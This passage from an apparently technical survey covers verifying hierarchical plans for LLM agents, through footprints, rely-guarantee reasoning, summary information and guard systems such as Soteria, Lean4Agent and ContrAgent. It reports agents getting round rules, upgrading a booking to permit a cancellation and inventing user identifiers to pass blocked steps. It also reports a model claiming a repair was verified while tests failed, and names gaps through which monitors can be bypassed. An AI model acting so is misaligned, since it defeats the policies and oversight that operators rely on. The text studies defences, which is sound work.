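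Checking a hierarchical plan is hard even when the checker is given an executable sequence of actions, the actions have no preconditions or effects, and tasks are broken down only twice. Behnke and colleagues show this by translating a puzzle known to be hard into a plan. The puzzle is to choose at most *k* junctions on a road map so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end. In the translation, each road is a task that can become an action for either of its two junctions, and the sequence of actions limits how often each junction can appear. To match the actions to the tasks, the checker has to solve the puzzle.

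Checking a plan remains difficult even if the planner supplies the decomposition, the list of how it divided each task. If a plan contains six actions called "send email", the checker still has to work out which of them corresponds to which leaf of the tree, while respecting the required order. Behnke and colleagues prove that this matching problem is NP-complete too. If the planner also supplies the matching, comparing the plan with the tree becomes easy, since the checker only has to compare the ordering of each pair of steps. An agent's software can supply the matching by giving each action an identifier and recording the subtask that produced it.

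Checking can still be hard when the plan leaves some steps unordered. In this work, a plan counts as executable if at least one order of its steps runs successfully, and finding that order can be NP-complete. Declared independence makes this easier if the plan leaves two steps unordered only when they are independent, with preconditions counted as reads. The checker can then turn any permitted order into any other by swapping neighbouring independent steps, without changing the result. It therefore needs to test only one order, because if that order runs, they all do. Requiring every permitted order to run also suits parallel agents better than requiring just one, because nobody controls which order will occur.

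Behnke and colleagues identify another easy case, in which every way of dividing a task puts its subtasks in a fixed order. Verifying a sequence of actions is then like checking a sentence against a grammar. But this restriction rules out parallel subtasks.

### When subtasks share state

Many useful subtasks have to share data, but concurrent separation logic still allows them to be checked separately if they can take turns using it. The designer puts the shared data behind a lock and writes down an invariant, a fact that must be true whenever nobody holds the lock. Each subtask may assume the invariant when it takes the lock and must restore it before releasing the lock. In the earlier example, a report came out $100 short because it ran during a bank transfer. With the invariant "the two balances add up to $3,000", the transfer may briefly break the invariant while holding the lock, but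 the report can read the balances only once the invariant is true again.

Rely-guarantee reasoning, which Jones introduced in the 1980s, also covers subtasks that share data without taking turns. It adds to each subtask's contract a rely condition, which describes the changes by others that the subtask can tolerate, and a guarantee, which limits the changes that the subtask makes itself. The checker examines each subtask on the assumption that others change the state only as its rely condition permits. It then checks that the other subtasks' rely conditions permit every change that the subtask's guarantee allows.

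Suppose one subtask approves a $60 purchase if an account holds at least $60, while another makes deposits into the same account. Their footprints overlap, so they fail the independence test. But the approval relies only on the balance not falling, and the second subtask can guarantee this because it only makes deposits. The balance therefore stays at or above $60 after the approval checks it. If the second subtask made withdrawals instead, it could not give this guarantee and the comparison would fail. The comparison would also fail if the approval had to record the exact final balance, because a later deposit could make that figure out of date.

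Checking each subtask on the assumption that the others keep their guarantees is not circular, because the guarantees cover individual changes. If any subtask broke its guarantee, there would be a first change that did so. Until then all the others would have kept their guarantees, so this subtask's rely condition would have held. The checker has already shown that the subtask keeps its guarantee under that condition, so a first breach is impossible.

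The drawback of rely-guarantee reasoning is that somebody has to describe the interference. Brookes and O'Hearn note that a rely-guarantee proof of the parallel sorting program would have to spell out possible interference between the halves and then rule it out, even though the halves never touch the same data. It makes sense to use the footprint test first and write rely and guarantee conditions only for the pairs that fail it.

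Researchers have only begun to apply this to LLM agents. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) presents a system in which the model proposes each action and a small program decides whether to allow it. The program checks the precondition, runs the action, checks the postcondition and issues a certificate that the proof assistant Lean can verify. A longer certificate links the steps, and each step must start in exactly the state where the previous one ended. Lean has checked a proof that every step in such a chain is safe.

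In a test with a small sample, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into an agent's runs on a small file system. The checks blocked 12 of them, well short of his 95% target but more than the 5 blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. They blocked none of the 6 legitimate actions that deleted or changed files. The six misses came from what people had written in the contracts, not from the theorem. Five were deletions within a limit of five, which the contracts allowed, and the sixth was a file move whose contract lacked a condition on the file's age.

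The chain cannot represent two tool calls that start from the same state. For parallel calls, Koomullil proposes rely-guarantee reasoning, in which each branch would declare which changes it tolerates and what it guarantees, and the checker would compare these declarations. He specifies this extension but has not yet mechanized it, so Lean cannot check such a certificate. His experiment did not test the extension either.

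The deletion limit shows why the sequential checks can't run side by side unchanged. Suppose the agent has deleted four files and two parallel branches are each about to delete one more. Both read a count of four, both pass, and the total reaches six. Under rely-guarantee reasoning, each branch would have to rely on the count not rising between its check and its deletion. Neither branch could guarantee this for the other, so the checker would reject the plan before either deleted a file.

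## How declarations carry through the levels of a plan

In the bank example, each subtask has so far been a single row in a table, but in a hierarchical plan B and C usually have subtasks of their own. To compare B with C, a checker needs a footprint for each parent. The simplest rule is to take the union of the children's reads and the union of their writes, then add whatever the parent reads or writes itself, for example when it combines their results.

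Two parents then pass the footprint test exactly when every step under one is independent of every step under the other, because an item can appear in both parents' lists only if a step under each parent uses it. If each parent has ten steps, one comparison of two long lists replaces 100 comparisons of short ones.

### Checking the union from the bottom up

Shanghooshabad builds the union rule into a check called FNF-4, the last of four conditions that a library of FAOP workflows must meet. In FAOP, a workflow is a procedure that can call other procedures, and its author lists the resources it needs. The compiler starts with the procedures that call nothing and collects the resources their actions name. It then works upward, adding each procedure's resources to those of its callers. This process always ends because FAOP forbids procedures from calling themselves, directly or indirectly. The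 compiler rejects any procedure whose written list omits a resource it collected or includes one it didn't.

In the theory's worked example, the procedure that summarizes a customer's activity lists one resource, a language model. If someone adds an action that uses the delivery service and forgets to update the list, the compiler reports the delivery service as missing. The statement workflow at the top must list all five resources used anywhere below it. Each entry keeps the name of the procedure it came from, so when two parents conflict, software can trace the conflict to particular steps.

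The union doesn't have to include everything a child handles. A FAOP procedure returns only its declared outputs, so its intermediate results stay out of the caller's footprint. This applies only to data inside the workflow. A temporary file in a shared folder still belongs in the parent's footprint, because another subtask could overwrite it.

FNF-4 only compares declarations with each other and doesn't enforce them. The program that runs the workflow must block calls to unlisted resources, and someone must decide which resources to approve. A parent's list also doesn't give its children permission to use the resources on it. The statement workflow lists the delivery service because one of its procedures uses it, but the summarizing procedure still has no right to send anything. The lists in the worked example don't show whether a procedure reads or writes each resource. The independence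 test also needs this information and must assume a write without it.

### Two subtasks and one audit log

Suppose B, which orders the card, and C, which compiles the report, each end by adding a line to the bank's audit log. The write lists are now {card order, audit log} for B and {report on her screen, audit log} for C. The two subtasks were independent before, but now they fail the test because both write to the log. If every subtask logged its work, the union rule would make every subtask conflict with every other.

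The easiest response for the checker is to run B and then C, which requires only the parents' footprints. Say that ordering the card takes 40 seconds, compiling the report takes 60, and each log entry takes one. The two subtasks then take 102 seconds instead of 61. The delay can be much longer if B has to wait for the bank to validate the change of address, since the customer would be waiting for a report unrelated to her card.

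The checker can instead expand both subtasks by one level and compare their steps. Of the four pairs, only the two log entries conflict. With a single arrow from B's entry to C's, the whole job takes 61 seconds. The checker can still examine B and C separately, because swapping neighbouring independent steps turns any permitted run into one where all of B runs before C.

That argument requires all the arrows between B's steps and C's steps to point the same way. Suppose both subtasks also store their own name in a "last action" field. If B writes to the log first but C writes to the field first, the log has B's line before C's and the field ends up holding B's name. Running one subtask after the other, in either order, would not produce this combination.

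The last option is to declare that the two appends commute, so that neither has to wait. This saves no time here because B finishes first anyway, but if the arrow ran from C's entry to B's, B would sit idle for about 20 seconds. The declaration needs evidence about the log itself. Two overlapping appends can lose a line unless each is a single uninterruptible step. Even if each is, their order matters when every entry contains a checksum of the one before, a common protection against tampering. FAOP's independence test doesn't accept declarations of commutation. Expanding one level is probably the better default, but establishing commutation makes sense for a tool that almost every subtask uses, since the work has to be done only once.

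### What a subtask must do and what it may do

Expanding every subtask would lose the advantage of a hierarchy. A checker therefore has to determine, before expanding anything, whether two subtasks are certain to conflict, might conflict or cannot conflict. Planning researchers developed a method for this in the late 1990s. *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* (Clement, Durfee and Barrett, 2007) presents it in full, with proofs and experiments. The method attaches to each task a summary of the conditions it needs before it starts, those that have to hold while it runs and those that it leaves in place when it ends. Each condition is labeled "must" if it applies however the task is carried out, or "may" if it applies only under some choices. It is also labeled with when it applies, for example at the start or throughout.

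Their main example is a factory with three managers. The production manager combines parts A and B into part G, on either of two machines, M1 and M2, and then turns G into part H on M2. The facilities manager takes each machine out of use to service it, the inventory manager moves other parts around, and all three share two transport vehicles. The summary for making H lists part A as something the plan must have at the start and M1 as something it may need. The plan makes G itself, so G is not a precondition, but it still appears among the conditions that hold during the plan because another manager could make the plan fail by taking G partway through.

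The algorithm computes a parent's summary only from the summaries of its immediate children, which is fast but loses some information. For example, every way of making H uses M2, but the summary lists M2 only as a precondition that may apply. The step that makes G may need M2 and may leave it available afterwards, but its summary doesn't record that these two possibilities occur together, so the algorithm can't rule out that this step supplies M2 to the next one. This loss doesn't matter when a checker looks for possible conflicts, but it can make a certain conflict look like only a possible one.

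Summaries can also cover quantities. In another of the paper's examples, a Mars rover's trip uses between 4 and 6 watts at peak, depending on the route. With 3 watts available, every route fails. With 4 watts the trip may work, and with 6 watts the rover can take any route.

Software can use the summaries to check whether a set of tasks, in a given order, will succeed however each one is expanded. Clement and colleagues call this relation CanAnyWay, and it holds if no task may destroy a condition that another needs. A second relation, MightSomeWay, holds if at least one way of expanding the tasks might succeed. The quick test for it looks only for conflicts that must happen. If it finds one, the search can safely abandon that arrangement, but if it finds none, there may still be no expansion that works.

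The search begins with the top-level tasks. If CanAnyWay holds, it has found a solution. If MightSomeWay fails, it drops the arrangement. Otherwise it adds an ordering, rules out one of the alternatives or expands a task, preferably the one with the most conflicts. In the factory, the search found solutions at three levels of detail:

| How far the search expanded the plans | Computing time (seconds) | Completion time of the combined plan |
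|---|---|---|
| Top level only | 1.9 | 210 |
| Intermediate level | 69 | 180 |
| Lower level | 667 | 170 |

At the top level, the managers work one after another, as B and C do when the checker orders each as a whole. The last solution shortens the plan by 19% but takes about 350 times as much computing. The top-level solution also lets the production manager choose a machine later, because CanAnyWay has already covered both choices.

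Lower levels take more computation mainly because they contain more tasks to arrange. If every task has three subtasks, there are 3 tasks one level down and 27 three levels down. In Clement and colleagues' analysis, the number of arrangements grows like *k* raised to the number of tasks, for some constant *k*. With *k* = 2, that gives 8 arrangements for 3 tasks and about 134 million for 27.

The experiments support the method, with some exceptions. On 24 problems in which rescue vehicles shared single-lane roads, the best search with summaries found the optimal plan for 13 within a fixed limit, and the best search without them found it for 12. On most problems, though, the search with summaries examined 10 to 100 times fewer possibilities. Results with simulated rovers were more mixed. Summaries often slowed the planner down when the rovers had no shared radio channel and a solution existed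 only deep in the hierarchy, because the planner had wasted time at the upper levels.

These conditions are either true or false, and two tasks conflict only when one makes false a condition that the other needs. Two appends to the audit log therefore don't conflict unless somebody has described the log as unavailable while in use. The method avoids some false alarms this way, but it relies heavily on the person who writes the descriptions.

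It also requires a library of every permitted way to carry out each task. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) presents techniques for automatically extracting preconditions and effects from such a library. An LLM agent that makes up its own subtasks has no library to summarize, so someone has to declare in advance what an unexpanded subtask may do.

### When an upper-level result survives expansion

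A plan that looks sound at the upper level may have no workable details. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, describe hierarchies in which this can't happen. A hierarchy has the property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, every abstract solution can be expanded into one without changing the upper level. CanAnyWay is much stronger because it requires every expansion to work, not just at least one. If an abstract plan has 20 possible expansions and only one succeeds, it satisfies downward refinement but not CanAnyWay.

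Preserving independence requires a different condition. Two independent subtasks remain independent after expansion if the children of each stay within the footprint declared for their parent, because footprints that don't overlap have no overlapping parts. This holds even if an expansion fails to achieve its task.

Conversely, a plan's subtasks can lose their independence even when the plan has a workable expansion. Bacchus and Yang study hierarchies in which the upper level ignores some preconditions and the lower levels insert steps to satisfy them. Suppose the bank's upper-level plan ignores the rule that the bank must assess a recent change of address before it issues a card. The lower level can satisfy the rule by inserting a step that notifies the customer at her former address. The plan now works, but the new step writes to the bank's outgoing mail, which B's footprint did not include,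 so the checker has to compare B again with every other subtask that uses the mail.

Bacchus and Yang acknowledge in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that hierarchies with downward refinement are also uncommon in practice. They model the failures by giving each abstract solution a probability *p* of having a workable expansion at the next level. If *p* is 0.9, a particular chain of expansions has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of succeeding through five levels. If *p* is 0.7, the chance is about 17%. When an expansion fails, the planner must go back up and try another abstract solution, and the checker must repeat its comparisons for whatever changed. In experiments with two planners, abstraction made the search more efficient only when most abstract solutions could be expanded. In other hierarchies it sometimes made the search less efficient.

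Their model also assumes that the planner can fill in the details of each part separately, so independence between subtasks saves work for the planner as well as the checker. Suppose each part needs *k* actions and the planner has *b* options for each action. The planner searches about 3*bᵏ* possibilities for three independent parts, but about *b*³ᵏ if the parts interact and it must solve them together. With three options and four actions per part, that is 243 possibilities compared with 531,441.

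### Subtasks created after the check

An LLM agent often adds a subtask after its parent has passed the check. Suppose the subagent working on C finishes the spending report and decides to mail the customer a paper copy too. This new subtask reads the address on file, which A writes. By the union rule, C now reads the address too, so A and C are no longer independent, although the checker has already passed them.

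The checker can respond by widening C's footprint, comparing C with A and B again, and holding back the new step until A has finished. In a deeper tree it has to repeat this at every level up to the root, because each ancestor's footprint may grow. The comparisons take little compute, but they may come too late. If the new child corrects an April transaction, the correction won't reach a subtask that has already used the old figure.

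The alternative is to treat the parent's footprint as a limit on its children's. A new child that stays within the limit can't invalidate any comparison between its parent and the rest of the plan, although the checker still has to compare it with its siblings. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents that start other agents, applies such a limit to permissions. The software refuses a parent's request for a child whose permissions would exceed the parent's own. The rule has to allow for data the parent has created, since the parent can pass on access to it even though its original permissions don't list it. The software also gives each child its own branch and working copy of the project, which keeps children from overwriting one another's changes while they work.

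A ceiling must allow for subtasks not yet planned, so the parent conflicts with more of the plan. If C's footprint includes the address from the start, C must wait for A even when the customer wants no paper copy. FNF-4 instead rejects extra entries, so a parent cannot reserve resources for a future child. Shanghooshabad lets a planner generate a new procedure only if the procedure passes all four FAOP conditions before it runs, but leaves checking during execution to future work.

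A checker can also assume the worst about any child it hasn't examined. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) does this for programs that agents use. It combines their effects by union, and if a program starts another one, it assumes the second program can have every possible effect. If an analysis of the second program exists, the parent inherits only the effects found there. The assumption is safe, but it prevents a checker from treating an agent that can start unexamined subagents as independent of any other subtask, because the agent's assumed effects overlap with everything.

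*LCM* (2026), a system for managing what agents keep in their working context, requires a subagent to state which work it is handing over and which it is keeping before it can start another subagent. The software rejects the request if the subagent would keep nothing. This prevents endless delegation, but the descriptions don't list what each agent reads and writes, so a checker can't use them to test independence.

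*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies its control where a subtask affects the outside world. A person approves one contract for the whole task, written in a fixed vocabulary of resources and effects. The agent may then add, replace, delegate or cancel subtasks under that contract, and each change leaves a record. Protected effects pass through a single gateway, so the agent can reorganize its plan without needing a new contract approved each time. The guarantee covers only effects that go through the gateway. If a subagent can send the paper copy of the letter through a mail service that isn't connected to the gateway, the gateway can't stop it.

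## Proving a plan from the contracts of its parts

A checker can use footprints to show that two subtasks don't interfere with each other, but it has to reason from contracts to show that each subtask does its job and that the two together follow the rules. Soteria, which He and colleagues built at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, does this by trying to prove an LLM agent's plan correct before the agent calls any tool. When one plan uses another, the proof relies on the smaller plan's contract instead of its steps, so it assumes some independence that the contract doesn't state.

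### Plans that a proof tool can read

A proof tool can't work with a plan in ordinary English, so Soteria has the LLM write its plan in a small programming language. The result is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the procedure and whose arrows are mostly tool calls. An arrow may have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the plan can follow the arrow. Every path ends in an accepting stage, where the task is complete, or in a halting stage, where the plan cannot safely continue. Soteria rejects plans that contain loops.

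The faulty cancellation plan mentioned earlier has four working stages:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to stage 4. Otherwise halt, because the policy doesn't permit the cancellation.
4. Cancel the reservation and finish.

Soteria also needs the airline's rules in a form that a proof tool can read. An LLM drafts them from the written policy and the descriptions of the tools, and people then go through the policy clause by clause to correct the draft and fill gaps. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of test tasks and produced 98 rules, 24 of them for the airline. The rule about flown flights is:

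∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c*′: NoFlown. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c*′.result = true

Every call *c* that cancels a reservation must come after a call *c*′ that checked the same reservation and confirmed that the customer had not flown any of its flights. The symbol ≺ means "happened before".

### What Soteria proves before the run

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each stage *s* it builds a formula Σ(*s*), which describes everything known to hold when the plan reaches that stage. Passing a guard adds the guard's condition to the formula, and calling a tool adds the tool's postcondition. If several arrows lead to the same stage, Soteria joins their formulas with "or".

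Dafny first has to prove that every tool call satisfies the tool's precondition. For a call to tool *a* at stage *s* under guard *g*, this means proving

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*ₐ

where *P*ₐ is the precondition. It must also prove that the plan cannot get stuck. Some run must be able to reach each stage, and at least one way out must always be open:

Σ(*s*) ⇒ (*g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ)

Stage 3 passes this test because every booking is either at most 24 hours old or older than that. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would not cover a booking made exactly 24 hours ago, and the proof would fail.

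The last property is that every possible run obeys every rule. To prove this, Soteria keeps an imaginary log of calls, which starts empty and grows as the proof follows each path through the plan. It also tracks which tool results went into each value, so a rule can require that a refund amount come from the reservation record, which prevents the model from making one up.

The cancellation plan fails here because, on the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains one cancellation and no check for flown flights, which the rule requires first. Soteria returns the name of the broken rule to the planner, which can repair the plan by adding the check after the lookup. If none of the planner's eight retries produces a complete proof, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly proved plan and warns the agent which rules remain unproved.

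A complete proof also depends on accurate tool contracts. If the cancellation tool does something that its contract omits, Dafny cannot detect it.

### What the proof assumes about a sub-plan

Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel her reservation and refund her. The planner can write a short parent plan that uses two ready-made sub-plans, CANCEL and REFUND. To verify the parent plan, Soteria proves that each sub-plan's precondition holds at the point of use and assumes that its postcondition holds afterward, without examining the sub-plan's steps.

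To show that other facts still hold after CANCEL, a checker needs a specification of what CANCEL leaves unchanged, which is the condition in the frame rule. Soteria's contracts don't contain this information. A tool's precondition covers its inputs and its postcondition covers its inputs and outputs, so neither describes the rest of the database. A plan can state what it requires, what it ensures and which sub-plans it uses, but the language has no clause for what the plan may change or must leave unchanged. CANCEL's contract uses the word "unchanged" only for the one reservation, and only when the policy forbids cancelling it.

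After a sub-plan runs, the proof keeps the facts it had before. This is correct for the plan's own variables, because a price that the plan looked up earlier stays in its variable, but the database may have changed. Suppose the parent looks up a $400 reservation, runs CANCEL and then runs REFUND for $400. If the cancellation tool automatically refunds the fare, and its contract mentions only the reservation's status, the customer receives $800. Each contract is true, and the proof succeeds because it assumes that CANCEL changes nothing relevant to REFUND. The checker infers this independence, which nobody declared, because CANCEL's contract doesn't mention a refund.

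Most of the airline's 24 rules only require an action to follow some earlier check, and these can be proved within a single sub-plan. For example, if every cancellation inside CANCEL follows a check for flown flights, running other sub-plans before or after CANCEL can't remove that check from the record, so a proof about CANCEL alone covers the whole run. Rules that span two sub-plans raise a separate problem.

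The airline's rule on transfers to a human has a different form. If the agent has looked up a reservation, it must check for flown flights before it transfers the customer. Suppose one sub-plan looks up a reservation to answer a question about baggage, and another transfers the customer to a human. Each obeys the rule by itself, because the first contains no transfer and the second contains no lookup. But if the second runs after the first, the agent transfers the customer without the required check.

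He and colleagues don't describe a step that would prove such a rule in advance. Soteria verifies each plan separately, starting from an empty log, and the parent's proof doesn't include the calls inside its sub-plans. The lookup and the transfer would therefore never appear in the same log. The run-time monitor, however, keeps one record of the entire run and tests each proposed call against it, so it would block the transfer until the agent had checked for flown flights.

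Here the late discovery adds one call. It would do more harm if a rule prohibited a combination of actions and the agent had already taken the first, irreversible one. Soteria also has a strict mode for high-stakes work, in which the agent may take only the steps of a fully proved plan and no monitor checks the record. As He and colleagues describe it, neither the proof nor the strict mode would stop the faulty transfer. Running the monitor in strict mode as well would remedy this and add very little time.

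So the advance proof assumes that no sub-plan changes anything another relies on, except through the values they pass, and that no rule connects calls in different sub-plans. These assumptions are fairly modest for one airline customer, whose sub-plans run in sequence. They would be much riskier for subagents working in parallel on shared files. A designer could reduce these assumptions by adding to each contract a footprint and a list of the rule-related calls the sub-plan may make. A checker could then detect the broken rule from the entries "may look up a reservation" and "may transfer the customer", without opening either sub-plan.

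### What the proofs and the monitor achieved

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 online shop tasks and 43 tasks involving files, documents and command lines. They compared it with three other guards and with no guard. With Soteria, no run broke a rule under any model (100% conformance), while no alternative exceeded 93%. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule, first with Soteria and then with the best alternative for that model and set of tasks.

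| Model | Airline | Online shop | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 / 50.0 | 35.1 / 20.2 | 11.6 / 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 38.6 | 16.3 / 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 / 30.0 | 56.1 / 31.6 | 9.3 / 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 / 56.0 | 90.4 / 46.5 | 18.6 / 11.6 |

The perfect conformance came from the monitor. On the airline tasks, an unproved plan without sub-plans or a monitor led to 13 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 with Gemini. Proving the plans reduced these only to 10 and 24, mainly because an agent is free to depart from a proved plan. Adding sub-plans changed the counts to 12 and 22, and adding the monitor brought both to zero. The zero counts are almost true by definition, since the same formulas determine what the monitor blocks and what counts as a violation.

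The gains in completed tasks are more informative, but they have limits. On the file and document tasks, Opus completed 18.6% under Soteria and 30.2% with no guard if violations are ignored, so enforcing safety reduced completion there. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a guard that only monitors the run, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from about $0.32 to $0.80. On the file and document tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria cost less than using no guard.

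The best evidence for dividing the proof comes from a test that removed the library of sub-plans, so the planner had to write everything as one plan. With sub-plans, Soteria fully verified the plans in 65 of 68 planning turns, compared with 38 of 60 without them. On the first attempt, 48.5% passed with sub-plans and 23.3% without. Sub-plans also cut the median plan from 11 stages to 8. The remaining failures with sub-plans were easier to fix because they were mostly syntax errors, whereas plans without sub-plans kept breaking rules in ways that required a redesign.

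This test used one model and one set of tasks, but the difference is large. The test also shows that, besides making the proof smaller, contracts give the planner less to write, so it makes fewer mistakes.

### Lean4Agent and the assumption about model steps

Unlike Soteria's contracts, the workflows in *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) list the variables that each step reads and writes. Each step also contains an instruction for the model. The proof assistant Lean checks the workflow before it runs, and another layer of checks examines the record of the run afterwards.

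The first check is that each step reads only variables that the workflow started with or an earlier step supplied. In one faulty workflow, four parallel branches each save a list of papers, and the next step is supposed to merge the lists. Lean rejects the workflow because no step passes the branches' results back to the main workflow, so the merge step cannot read them.

The second check uses contracts. An LLM turns each instruction into preconditions and postconditions, and Lean tests whether earlier steps establish what each later step requires. For example, one step saves its evidence as "snippets", while the next needs "passages" and a "summary", which no earlier step has produced.

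Some requirements apply to the whole workflow, including one about independence. A workflow for multiple-choice questions judged options A to D in four steps, each with an instruction to judge its option independently of the others. The steps wrote to four different variables, so their declared lists met the footprint test. But they shared one conversation, so the model had its verdicts on A, B and C in its context when it judged D. Lean4Agent rejected this workflow, so a checker can detect when a workflow's structure conflicts with an instruction to be independent. Of 40 workflows for this kind of question, 21 failed verification, but only 8 still failed when Wang and colleagues removed the requirements on the whole workflow.

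The lists cover only the workflow's own variables, which is a serious gap. In a software repair workflow, the step that implements the repair edits source files, but the only variable it uses is the description of the problem. Two such steps running in parallel could overwrite each other's edits even if their lists don't overlap. The contracts don't rule this out, because a standard postcondition describes only the state after a step and can't express that the rest of the state is unchanged.

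Wang and colleagues assume that the model carries out its instructions, and don't prove this in Lean. Under their assumption, called LLMExec, a step whose preconditions hold can produce a state that satisfies its postconditions. They consider this reasonable because LLMs usually do well on short tasks.

Their experiments allow a rough test of the assumption. For each of two sets of tasks, they randomly chose three workflows that had passed verification and three that had failed it, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard software repairs, the workflows that passed solved 58.27% on average and those that failed solved 43.47%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.60% and 27.53%. If every step met its contract and the contracts captured the task, the workflows that passed would almost always succeed, but they left about 42% of the repairs and 63% of the questions unsolved.

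These averages don't show whether the steps broke their contracts or the contracts missed part of the task. In at least one failure, a step broke its contract. While repairing a bug in the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 treated its repair as verified although tests were still failing, so the verification step did not meet its postcondition. Even small failure rates add up over a long workflow.

The Lean version of the assumption has a logical weakness too. Under it, any step whose precondition holds has some later state that satisfies the postcondition. It doesn't mention the model, so a proof that uses it shows only that success is possible. It also covers steps with impossible postconditions. If a postcondition required a variable to be both an integer and a list, the assumption would imply that such a state exists, and Lean could prove anything from the contradiction. Lean4Agent could avoid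 the contradiction by requiring a proof that each postcondition is achievable.

That danger seems theoretical so far. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 annotations by hand and found 36 errors. All 36 made a requirement too lenient, but correcting them changed no verdict.

Lean4Agent is therefore more useful for finding badly designed workflows than for guaranteeing good results. The most direct evidence is the repair of a failing software workflow that ran each step in a separate conversation, so later steps lacked information found in earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues let the steps share a conversation, the workflow passed verification, and its success rate rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. In the multiple-choice workflow, however, sharing a conversation was the fault, so a checker needs information about which dependencies the task requires as well as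 which ones exist.

### Contracts that apply only during the run

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which enforces contracts while the agent works instead of proving the plan in advance. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorizations, the agent must obtain approval before a refund and stay within the authorized limit. Software turns each contract into a small automaton that reads the agent's calls one by one. If the limit is $42, ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund before the tool runs.

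ContrAgent checks the contracts separately, so an operator can see which one failed. It also tests in advance whether all the contracts can be satisfied at once. This test can reveal contradictions between contracts, but it doesn't show that any particular plan satisfies them.

In tests across seven customer-service domains with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 90% of the permitted tasks and ContrAgent blocked 98% of the forbidden ones. Without a guard, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks, but only 32% of the forbidden ones were blocked. A second LLM acting as a guard also blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, but it blocked so much else that the agent completed only 24% of the permitted ones. Xiao and colleagues apply each contract to one agent's record of calls and leave dividing contracts among several agents to future work.

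### A proof is only as good as the specification

All three systems check an agent against formulas that somebody wrote, and the formulas may not match what the organisation wants. This happens in Soteria's rules for an airline, which pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires the flight to have been cancelled or delayed, but no formula links the amount to the reason. Under the rules as He and colleagues list them, a plan that pays $100 per passenger for a delay would pass.

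A loophole can also span two procedures. In one run without a guard, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that the policy would let it cancel the booking. He and colleagues class this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but none of their 24 airline formulas prohibits it. If the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and checked for flown flights, the cancellation would satisfy every formula. The upgrade and the cancellation are each legitimate alone, but the agent made the upgrade only to allow the cancellation.

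Although people had reviewed these rules before the tests, He and colleagues had to correct some and add others while auditing the results. Soteria's 100% conformance therefore means that the runs obeyed the formulas, which is weaker than obeying the airline's policy.

Translation by an LLM alone can be much less reliable. Dantas and colleagues report results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard planning language. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. A proof tool would accept most of the wrong translations as input, and any proof from them would be about a different problem from the one the user described.

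Those figures are a poor guide to current models. Dantas and colleagues give them their lowest certainty rating because they come from a single benchmark, and *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that Planetarium covers only three classical planning domains. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six newer models on the narrower task of translating only goals, which were written by video-game testers. All six exceeded 92% correctness, and the best reached 96%.

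Even if an LLM had a 96% chance of translating each of the airline's 24 rules correctly, and its errors were independent, it would get all 24 right only about 38% of the time, so a few hours of human review per domain is still worthwhile.

Correct rules don't guarantee that the agent can finish its work either. In the experiment mentioned earlier, agents usually completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely when unsafe actions were blocked, and they often invented user identifiers to get past a blocked step. That study used two fairly small open-weight models. On Soteria's airline tasks, agents completed between 26% and 56% of tasks safely even with AgentSpec, which monitors the run without a proved plan. Much of the low completion rate in the earlier experiment is therefore probably due to the models and the type of guard.

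In a literature search carried out mainly in May 2026, Dantas and colleagues found that verified systems handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions. They thought verifying critical segments and combining the guarantees was promising, but nobody had demonstrated this at scale for plans that an agent makes as it goes. They found one system that could respond to a violation by replacing a single action, but none that could generate a new segment satisfying all the constraints.

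Soteria came later and makes progress on both problems. It writes and checks a new plan at each turn of a conversation, so an agent no longer needs a complete plan before a proof tool can help. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for another route in a plan that Soteria has already checked. But the plans are still short, and the planner builds them from a library of sub-plans verified in advance. Each new proof also starts with an empty log, so it doesn't cover rules that connect this turn's calls with calls from earlier turns. Only the monitor checks these rules, one call at a time.

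## Tests and model judges for each subtask

Nobody has formally defined a good summary of a news article, so a proof tool can't prove that a subtask will write one. A checker can still test the summary or ask another model to judge it. Unlike a proof, either check covers only one result, but neither needs a formal contract, and an LLM can write the tests at the same time as the plan.

### A planner that writes its own tests

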